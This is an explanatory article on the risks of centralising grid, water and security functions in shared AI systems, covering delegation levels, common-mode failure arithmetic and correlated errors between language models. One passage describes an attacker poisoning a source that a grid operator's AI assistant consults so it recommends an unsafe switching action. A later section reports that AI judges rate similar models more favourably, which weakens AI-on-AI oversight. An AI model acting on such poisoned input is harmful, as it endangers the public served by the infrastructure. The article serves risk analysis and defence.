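# Centralising security-critical infrastructure in AI systems: failure modes and safeguards

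## What does it mean to centralise a security function in AI?

Every country depends on services such as electricity, clean water and food, and on agencies that watch its borders and look for terrorists. Engineers and officials computerised much of this work decades ago and are now giving parts of it to artificial intelligence. The term covers both small models trained for one task, such as forecasting wind, and large language models that read documents and operate other software.

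A security function is centralised in AI when many sites, or several services, depend on one AI system, or on one model, supplier, database or authority behind it. Organisations centralise to coordinate and share skills, but one fault can then reach every site at once, and by then staff may have lost the means to notice the fault, overrule the system or work without it.

### Infrastructure, operational technology and control authority

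*SoK*, a 2026 survey by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO, defines critical infrastructure as systems whose disruption would significantly affect public safety, economic stability, national security or essential services. Energy and water are standard examples. Border surveillance and counter-terrorism are state activities more than physical facilities, but their failure or misuse also endangers many people, so they are security-critical functions too, like electricity, water and food.

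Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. If a controller sends a wrong command, a tank can overflow or a district can lose power. In a power grid, sensors send measurements to a control room, where staff can open a breaker many kilometres away. Engineers call this arrangement SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). OT is hard to change because it runs continuously and much of it is old. Thapa and colleagues list short testing windows among the constraints that AI-security research commonly assumes away.

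Control authority is the power to decide what the equipment or the agency does. A person, an AI system or an intruder can hold it. Whoever has formal authority may not be the one who actually decides. In a scenario that Thapa and colleagues work through, an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. The operator, short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure, and so gives an order that the attacker chose.

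### Four kinds of centralisation

People use "centralised" for at least four arrangements. Some invented examples:

- One decision point: a single AI system sets the output of every power station in a region.
- One model or supplier: forty water companies run their own plants, and all of them use the same vendor's AI model.
- One data store or network: border posts use different software but check every traveller against one watch list in one cloud service.
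- One authority: each police force has its own AI tools, and one ministry can order all of them to flag a new category of person.

An organisation can have any of these without the others, and without AI. German grid companies already monitor and control their high-voltage networks largely from central control rooms, according to VDE's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, a paper on levels of autonomy in grid operation. Each control room is a decision point for its own network. The companies share data but keep their authority separate. When a transmission company, which runs the long-distance lines, sends switching commands to the regional company below it, the regional company checks every command before carrying it out, rather than letting the commands go straight into its control system.

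Dependence on a common model or supplier is the hardest kind of centralisation to see, because each operator looks independent. Thapa and colleagues use "AI supply chain" for everything needed to build and run an AI system, from training data and model weights to cloud providers and update channels. A compromise in this supply chain can produce a common-mode failure, in which otherwise independent organisations fail together from a shared cause.

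### The steps of delegation

Centralisation is the degree to which a system depends on one component, while delegation is how much that component is allowed to do. At the lowest level of delegation, an AI system only reads and presents data. At the next, it recommends actions that a person then takes or rejects. With more delegation, it acts after a person approves, or acts alone within limits that people set beforehand. At the highest level, it acts alone and people choose only its goals.

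Power grids have a more exact scale. In a 2020 paper, VDE ETG, the power-engineering society within the German electrical engineers' association VDE, described six levels modelled on those the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. The examples below come from that paper's account of German control rooms.

| Level | Who does what | Example in use when VDE ETG wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Staff read measurements, decide, and operate equipment by remote control | Remote switching |
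| 1, assistance | Software calculates in the background; it informs staff (1a) or proposes actions on which they decide (1b) | Forecasts of renewable output (1a); proposals for relieving an overloaded line (1b) |
| 2, partial automation | Staff start a function, which then regulates without further approval | Programmed switching sequences |
| 3, conditional automation | A condition that staff defined earlier starts the function, again without further approval | Disconnecting some customers when the grid's frequency falls too low |
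| 4, high automation | The grid runs itself in normal operation and common faults; staff step in for rare disturbances | None |
| 5, full automation | No operator; people set goals, conditions and rules, and start the system | None |

Two details matter when applying this scale to AI. First, "approval" at level 1b means that a person decides on each proposal, while at level 2 it means that the person approves the start of a function, which then takes as many actions as it needs. Second, levels 1 to 3 describe single functions and levels 4 and 5 describe the whole grid, so a control room can have many level-3 functions and still be far from level 4.

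The scale also leaves out how the software works. Disconnecting customers when grid frequency falls too low is a fixed rule, and engineers can work out in advance when it will trigger. A trained model doing the same job would also be at level 3, but its behaviour would be much harder to predict. So when VDE ETG placed the state of the art at levels 0 to 3, it was describing automation in general, most of it long established. According to the abstract of *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), a team was already revising the levels by June 2024, so they may change.

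A cruder test is often more useful in practice. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article of September 2026, argues that the label "agent" (roughly, a language model that can carry out steps without a person confirming each one) is not very informative, and that it is better to ask whether the system can only read data or can also write it. In the article's example, an agent in a grid company's planning office requests missing documents and enters what it reads into the planning data, while an agent in a live control room only reads. The office agent has more power to change things, although the control room sounds more dangerous.

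### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Electricity is the function with the fullest public record. Most AI tools used there plan, forecast or advise. Some have live control, but published accounts of these cases tend to be vague about who approves what.

Planning is the application furthest into daily use. Before a power station or data centre can join a grid, engineers simulate whether the lines can carry the extra load. T&D World cites more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting to connect in the United States at the end of 2025. Duke Energy, a large American utility, uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare these studies, which AWS claims has cut preparation time from about two weeks to hours. Conventional software still runs the physical simulations, and Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. This counts as assistance on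 the VDE scale, and it is separate from operating the breakers. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same kind of planning.

AI advice for grid control rooms is at the pilot stage. GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, is a language-model agent that helps staff investigate faults, check grid data and write documentation. The institute's *KI-Assistenz für die Netzleitwarte* (2026) describes a read-only connection to the grid operator's systems. The agent selects and runs conventional analysis tools, entirely on the grid operator's own hardware and without an internet connection, and the human operator remains responsible throughout. In April 2026 it had three pilot customers, including Munich's municipal utility, which was testing it on load-flow calculation (working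 out how much power each line carries). By July, VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) reported the first applications in operational grid environments, still read-only.

The same institute has an agent that does change settings. In simulations, Schäfer and Kummerow's agent consistently relieved overloaded lines across several scenarios by rerouting power or adjusting transformers. The two Fraunhofer projects give a fair picture of the field, in which researchers can build an agent that acts on a grid but grid companies are so far testing one that can't.

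The most ambitious American programme is the Genesis Mission, through which the US Department of Energy combines AI with supercomputers and scientific instruments. It has 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes its grid tools as aids for managing operations, speeding up connection studies and supporting operators in real time. Most of this work is still research. The first-phase awards fund teams to design and demonstrate research workflows, according to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026), which is involved in 42 of them. The laboratory is also evaluating AWS tools for grid emergencies such as hurricanes and wildfires, both in its own operations centre and against test scenarios (AZoM, *PNNL Utilizes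 Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). Work on nuclear plants aims to delegate more to AI. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports that a partnership is using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories.

One Genesis project that bears directly on centralisation is a "foundation model" for grids, a general model trained on grid data that many companies could adapt. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces three years of research on it, with the goal of simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours. Partners include Con Edison, National Grid, Alabama Power and New York's grid operator, and more than 150 organisations contribute to the wider effort. A related Brookhaven tool, GridSearch, already uses such a model to screen possible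 connection points for data centres. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, its lead scientist claims speedups of up to a thousandfold. AWS provides cloud and AI infrastructure for GridSearch, which makes it a common supplier to Duke's planning agents, the Pacific Northwest tests and Brookhaven's tool. None of these systems controls a breaker, so dependence on a shared supplier is growing faster here than delegation of control to AI.

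The clearest report of AI close to live control comes from China. In July 2026 the Yalong River Hydropower Development Company launched an AI platform for its 10-gigawatt hydropower, wind and solar base in Sichuan. *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the platform covers forecasting, dispatch (deciding how much each plant produces), monitoring and market trading. The article is from state media and does not specify whether staff approve each dispatch order, so the platform could be anywhere from level 1b to level 3. By the end of June 2026, China also had 20.4 gigawatts of adjustable capacity in virtual power plants, which are software platforms that pool many small batteries, car chargers and flexible loads and control them as one. The article reports that AI algorithms run these virtual plants, but it does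 not give the limits on the algorithms' control.

RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. It also describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings by themselves, though this delegates control building by building rather than centrally.

Regulators also lack full information about how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days; WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. The following month, Connecticut's attorney general asked for a similar inquiry. He knew that utilities were using AI, but the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review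 of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). His request covers electricity, gas and water systems (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026).

None of these deployments shows one AI system running several of a country's five security-critical functions. Each stays within the energy sector, and even the Yalong platform only combines several tasks at one group of plants. Such a system could still exist, because this evidence covers only electricity. It doesn't show what water companies, food suppliers, border forces or counter-terrorism agencies do, and the last two keep much of their technology secret. A single AI in charge of a nation's power, water and borders is therefore a hypothetical scenario to plan for. There are plans for closer integration within one sector. According to People's Daily Online, Chinese industry analysts expect AI eventually to combine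 generation forecasts, demand forecasts and fault detection in one coordination framework, and the country's five-year plan supports that direction.

### The case for centralising

People who want more of this have good reasons. Power flows through every connected line whoever owns it, so an action in one company's area can overload a neighbour's lines. Solar panels, batteries and car chargers multiply the number of devices that need coordinating, and VDE concludes that staff can no longer manage this complexity without extensive assistance and automation. In the same paper, VDE found that the live data link between larger and smaller German distribution companies was poorly developed. A system with data from the whole network could find remedies that no single company can, and could run existing lines closer to their limits until new ones are built.

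Speed is a second attraction. At Yalong, the hydrological office's director told People's Daily Online that the AI model had cut the time needed to analyse river inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes. The World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026) claims that human operators work in minutes, while AI-enabled systems can detect anomalies and reroute power in milliseconds. The article relies on statements from companies that sell storage and energy software, and its comparison overstates the advantage of central AI, because the fastest protective actions on a high-voltage grid are already automatic and take place in local equipment at the substation. A central system can instead speed up the slower work of forecasting, planning and agreeing on a joint response.

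RAND's researchers estimated the gains by modelling one bitterly cold week in Europe. They found that AI control of heating and cooling in buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent, while AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The large gain came from controllers in separate buildings, which need no common decision point. A second RAND result is harder to square with leaving each company to act alone. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, overall performance began to decline as more operators acquired AI, because those without it struggled to interpret and answer the others' unexpected moves. This could support the case for one coordinated system, but it equally supports slower adoption or rules on how operators signal their intentions. The result, as RAND reports it, also compares more adopters with fewer, not one shared AI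 with many separate ones.

The argument from expertise is probably the strongest, because it applies to operators who have no good alternative. AWS says that demand for connection studies is outpacing the supply of qualified engineers, and Fraunhofer IOSB-AST cites staff shortages and unevenly spread experience as reasons for building GridCompanion. VDE found that staff in Germany's distribution networks did operational planning in ordinary weekday hours and with little forecast data, while the transmission companies had a largely automated process that covered the next seven days. A small utility will never hire a team of AI researchers, but it can buy or borrow the result of their work, which may be why an association of American rural electric cooperatives is a partner in Brookhaven's grid model.

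However, utilities can share expertise without sharing control. Each utility can run GridCompanion separately, on its own machines and with its own data, so the utilities gain a common tool without a common decision point or database. They would still share the tool's model, including any flaws in it.

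## Why do shared systems fail differently from separate ones?

A flaw in a shared AI model matters more than the same flaw in one company's model, because emergency plans usually rely on help from neighbours. When one region's grid fails, surrounding regions send power and repair crews, but they can do this only while their own systems work. A fault in a system they all share can disable the surrounding regions at the same time, leaving them unable to help.

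### How one fault reaches many sites

The simplest case is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone stops the whole service. If one AI system sets the output of every power station in a region and nothing can replace it, its failure stops that work across the region at once. Engineers can find most single points of failure by taking a diagram of the system and asking what would happen if each part failed.

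A common-mode failure is harder to find, because the diagram shows several separate parts and not the cause they share. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause, which is the basic defect or event, and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several parts to it. In one of their examples, two pressure sensors back each other up but read from the same tap, so solids that plug the tap blind both. Their list of coupling factors includes the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Utilities that buy one vendor's AI model acquire at least the same design and the same software. (Engineers more often say "common-cause failure" and use "common-mode" for one kind of it, but the field has no generally accepted definition.)

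In a cascade, a failure in one component causes failures in others that depend on it. A power line trips, its load shifts to nearby lines, and those overload and trip in turn. A failure in one network can also worsen an unrelated failure in another, as when a telephone outage delays the crew repairing a power line.

One AI model can be a single point of failure or a source of common-mode failures, depending on how companies run it. If forty water companies call the same model through one cloud service, an outage of that service cuts all of them off from the model. If each company runs its own copy, that outage can't happen, but any flaw in the model is still in all forty copies. Using several vendors gives only partial protection. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely adopted model from the failure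 of several models together, which can happen when developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar architectures. The protection from a second vendor depends on how often different models err together, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Telling a common cause from a cascade

Suppose that ten water plants start adding the wrong amount of chlorine on the same afternoon. They may all have installed the same faulty update, in which case none of them affected any other. The timing alone therefore doesn't establish a cascade, in which the failure spread from one plant to another.

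A better test is whether the second plant would still have failed if engineers had kept the first one running. If so, the failure was common-mode rather than a cascade. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, includes this test by requiring common-cause failures to be "first-in-line" rather than the results of other failures. The order of events is of limited help, because although a sudden shock can stop every unit at once, a slow stress such as heat or vibration can stop them one after another, which looks like a cascade. To show a cascade, investigators need to find a physical or data path from each failure to the next and evidence that the failure travelled along it.

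Cascades and common-mode failures need different remedies. Islanding, which means running part of a network on its own, can stop a cascade but doesn't help when ten plants have installed the same bad update. Running different software at each plant protects against that, though it won't stop a line from overloading when its neighbour trips. A common-mode failure can also start a cascade, so one event may call for both remedies.

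Writers on AI risk often confuse common-mode failures with failures that spread from one system to another. Hacker and colleagues describe a language model's biased outputs as propagating across hiring, lending and content moderation, but this is a common-mode failure, since the lender's mistake does not cause the employer's. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by contrast, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that dependence on shared models or infrastructure may make failures correlated, but argue that the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need a separate explanation. Evidence that two models make the same mistakes is therefore not evidence that a mistake would spread through a power grid, which would require evidence about the grid.

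### What a backup is worth

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put a number on shared causes. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, divides a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the share of a component's failures that disable every unit at once. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten also disables the backups.

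Even a small β removes most of the benefit of a backup. Take two identical safety devices, either of which can do the job alone, and suppose that staff discover a dead device only at a regular test. If τ is the time between tests, Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both are dead when needed as approximately

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

Only the term for independent failures is squared, because it requires two separate faults, whereas one common cause is enough to disable both devices. With λτ = 0.02, a single device would have failed about 1 time in 100 when needed, and two fully independent devices would both have failed about 1 time in 7,500. With β = 0.1, both would have failed about 1 time in 900, and common causes would account for nine-tenths of those double failures.

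Adding more devices of the same kind doesn't help much either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare the two-device arrangement with one that has three devices and needs two of them to work. The common-cause term is the same for both, because in the model a shared cause always disables every device. This is a simplification, and engineers have other models in which a shared cause may disable only some of the devices.

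β is hard to choose. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that produces values of 0.5 to 5 per cent for logic solvers (the computers that decide whether to act) and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, runs from 0.1 to 30 per cent. Both depend heavily on judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary. Engineers wrote both checklists for safety equipment, not AI models. Two copies of one model will usually make the same mistake on the same input, so β for such errors could be close to 100 per cent.

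### Twenty regions, one controller

An invented example shows how this affects the choice between central and separate control. A country with twenty regions can give each region its own AI controller, which has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. Or it can build one central controller for all twenty, with better engineers and more testing, which has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in any year.

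On average, the separate controllers leave 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 regions without service per year, while the central one leaves 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. By this measure, the central controller is four times better.

Twenty regions failing together is worse than twenty regions failing in different years, because a region that fails alone can borrow power, water tankers and staff from its neighbours. The average is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect the extra damage. A simple way to include that damage is to let it grow with the square of the number of regions down, so that one region counts as 1, two as 4 and all twenty as 400.

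| Arrangement | Regions down per year, on average | Chance that all twenty fail in a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controllers, independent | 0.4 | effectively zero | 0.55 |
| Separate controllers, β = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| One central controller | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Separate controllers that always fail together, β = 1 | 0.4 | 2% | 8.0 |

The ranking changes because squaring the number of failed regions also counts the pairs that fail together. If N regions are down, N² equals N plus N(N − 1), where N(N − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of regions that are down. Twenty regions form 380 ordered pairs. With independent controllers, both regions in a given pair fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so expected damage is 0.4 + 380 × 0.0004, or about 0.55. With a central controller, both fail whenever it does, so expected damage is 0.1 + 380 × 0.005 = 2.0.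 Centralising makes a given pair 12.5 times more likely to fail together, even though each region is four times less likely to fail.

With β = 0.1, a shared cause has a 0.2 per cent chance of taking down all twenty separate controllers, and each also has a 1.8 per cent chance of failing by itself. Expected damage rises from 0.55 to about 1.3, and 0.8 of that comes from all twenty failing together, which happens once in 500 years on average. The average number of regions down barely changes, so a ministry that tracked only average outages would miss the rise in expected damage.

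Centralising can therefore lower the average failure rate and still raise the expected harm. It doesn't always do so, and the example shows what the answer depends on:

- How damage grows. If it merely adds up, region by region, the central controller wins easily. With independent separate controllers, the ranking changes when damage grows with roughly the power 1.5 of the number of regions down.
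- How reliable the central controller is. Its chance of failing would have to drop below about 0.14 per cent a year to beat independent controllers, or below about 0.32 per cent to beat controllers with β = 0.1.
- How separate the separate controllers are. Once β passes about 0.2, the central controller is better. Twenty copies of one flawed model that always fail together are four times worse than the central controller, although on an organisation chart they look decentralised.
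- Whether people can cope without it. Suppose that each region had an even chance of carrying on by hand after a central failure, independently of the rest. The central controller's score would fall from 2.0 to about 0.53, slightly better than that of independent controllers with no such fallback.

Some of the example's assumptions bias the comparison. Treating a year as one period counts a failure in January and another in July as simultaneous, which overstates the expected damage from separate controllers. If their failures never overlapped, it would be 0.4 rather than 0.55. On the other hand, the example leaves out any benefit from a central controller coordinating the regions better on ordinary days. It also assumes that all regions are the same size and all outages last equally long.

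The example also assumes that everyone can tell when a controller has failed. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that AI systems often degrade silently. When conditions change or a supplier alters the model, the system keeps answering on time and in the right format, but its answers become less accurate. For example, a lender's credit-scoring model may drift as the firm takes on a new kind of customer, while every availability monitor shows normal operation. Shelby writes about finance, but a model that forecasts water demand could drift in the same way. Sharing one model across neighbouring regions makes this harder to catch because the regions' forecasts can agree and all be wrong, whereas a disagreement between forecasts from different models warns staff that something may be wrong.

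### Accidents that nobody could have listed in advance

In the example, one region's failure never affects another's controller, but in real networks regions can affect each other. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, built a theory of accidents on such interactions in a 1984 book. He asked whether a system's interactions are complex, meaning that its parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. He also asked whether the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another quickly and there is little time to stop and think.

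Perrow argued that in a system both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the trouble will spread before anyone understands it. He called these failures "normal accidents" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. He also warned that extra safety devices can make things worse, since each one adds parts that can interact.

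Perrow's theory poses a dilemma for anyone deciding whether to centralise. Tightly coupled systems need central authority, because there is time only for a rehearsed response that everyone follows at once. When interactions are complex, the people close to the equipment are best placed to understand a surprise and improvise, so authority needs to be local. A system with both properties needs both kinds of authority, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide them together. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

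Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control, nuclear power operations and naval aircraft carriers. They found staff who treated small errors as warnings, trained constantly and kept spare people and equipment on hand. They also found that authority shifted with the situation. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command in routine work, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing. If they were right, one organisation can be centralised at some moments and decentralised at others, which Perrow had doubted.

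The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. A long safe record does not refute Perrow, who expected such accidents to be rare. The Berkeley group chose its organisations because they had succeeded, so its cases don't show how many other organisations followed the same practices and had disasters anyway. The two sides largely agree on what makes a system dangerous, though, and their dispute is mostly about how far good management can make up for it.

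A central AI controller could move a power grid up or down Perrow's scales of coupling and complexity. It could tighten the coupling by running lines closer to their limits, which is one of the attractions of central control but uses up the slack that gives staff time to react. Hacker and colleagues also link tight coupling to small disturbances that grow into large failures. But separate AI systems can create complex interactions too. In RAND's grid simulations, operators without AI struggled to interpret the others' moves. A controller that sees the whole network might remove some of those surprises but add new ones inside its own model.

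Research on high-reliability organisations sets a demanding standard for a control system shared across regions. The aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers in that research practise the dangerous task every working day. Staff who supervise an AI system that almost always works get very little practice with its failures, and they would have the least practice with a failure that hits every region at once.

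### Losses when nothing breaks

The failures described so far all require a fault. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works as intended and is more accurate than what it replaced.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but still imperfect and gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

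The argument starts with two firms competing to hire, each choosing between its own human evaluator and a shared algorithm that is equally accurate. If one firm uses the algorithm, the other does better with its human evaluator, because when it hires second, an independent opinion is worth more than the second name on a list its rival has already used. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either option. Both firms would then be better off if neither used the algorithm, because a firm with a human evaluator does better when its rival has one too, since a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm improves slightly further, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both remain worse off than they would be with human evaluators.

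The proof requires that an independent opinion be worth having and that a less accurate rival leave better candidates. These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not in all. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, so firms should use the most accurate ranking available. With another error model and fifteen candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, its accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence.

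The losses in their worked examples are also small. In one example with three candidates, welfare is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected gain falls from about 0.552 to 0.551.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable when no firm can gain by switching source. The proof compares that outcome with the best arrangement. If at least half the value in the best arrangement lies in candidates whom firms earlier in the queue have already hired, the actual outcome contains that value too. Otherwise, more than half lies in candidates still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could collect at least that much by switching, one at a time,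 to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, together they must already be getting at least that much.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this a rather reassuring answer, and for hiring it probably is. It is less reassuring for infrastructure because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A model that an attacker has corrupted, or one facing conditions unlike its training data, could violate this assumption, and if there is no limit on how badly it does so, the loss can also grow without limit. The second is that no choice is worth less than zero, but a wrong switching command on a power grid can certainly be worse than doing nothing. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow negative values, they can construct cases in which the best arrangement does good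 overall while the shared algorithm does net harm.

The hiring model doesn't transfer directly to pumps and breakers, because one water company's pump doesn't take away an option that another company wanted. It fits counter-terrorism better. Two agencies that rank leads with the same system and divide the list between them will investigate the top of one list. If the system ranks a dangerous person near the bottom, neither agency will investigate him. A second, independent ranking would offer another chance of finding him, even if it were less accurate on average.

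## Does a second AI model provide real redundancy?

A second model helps only when it is right on the cases that the first gets wrong. In the late 1970s, software engineers developed N-version programming in the hope that separately written programs would fail on different cases. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once, and the vote removes almost every error. This is a form of design diversity, which guards against design flaws by building one function in several different ways.

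### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they published their full account in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th program.

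Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and the published statistics imply that independent programs would have done so on about 126. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

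Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students rejected Knight and Leveson's result. They blamed a casual development process and too little testing, and pointed to a UCLA study in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote compares outputs, so what matters is whether programs fail on the same input. In their own data, quite different faults had produced joint failures. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. The reply is one side's account of the dispute, but it also cites a NASA-led group, including one of the critics, that used programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and again found that failures were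 not independent.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, while a vote among three failed on about 40. Based on the programs' individual failure counts, the vote would have failed on only about 1 case per million if failures were independent. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, rather than several hundred.

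*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight of their programs passed the 200-case screen, and two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was to compute the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Voting in groups of three cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

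### The arithmetic of two models

Let e1 and e2 be the error rates of two models, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 when an error by one gives no information about the other, and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same cases. The probability that both are wrong is then

P = e1·e2 + ρ·√(e1(1 − e1)·e2(1 − e2))

The first term is the chance that both models are wrong by coincidence, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25 per cent of cases. With ρ = 0.5, both are wrong in about 2.6 per cent. Adding the second model then roughly halves the errors that get through, compared with a twentyfold reduction if the errors were independent.

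Correlation between models' errors matters more as the models get better. If two models are each wrong once in a thousand cases, a ρ of 0.5 makes joint errors about 500 times more frequent than they would be if the models were independent. The correlation also becomes harder to measure. If each model errs once in 10,000 cases, independent models would err together once in 100 million, and no utility has that many test cases. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

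The formula covers all errors, including cases where the two models give different wrong answers. Those cases are less dangerous because the disagreement is a warning. An operator therefore needs to know how often both models are wrong at once and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more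 often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a similarity score called CAPA. It takes the observed agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce, and divides by the most that could remain:

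CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy.

They also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was better. If a utility has one model review another's switching advice, the reviewer could likewise approve mistakes it would have made itself.

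Newer models also tend to make errors together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses on 400 test pairs. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues calculate the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, the result is 1.4.

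Other tasks point the same way:

- Forecasting: *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. The human figures come from a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough.
- Law: in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.
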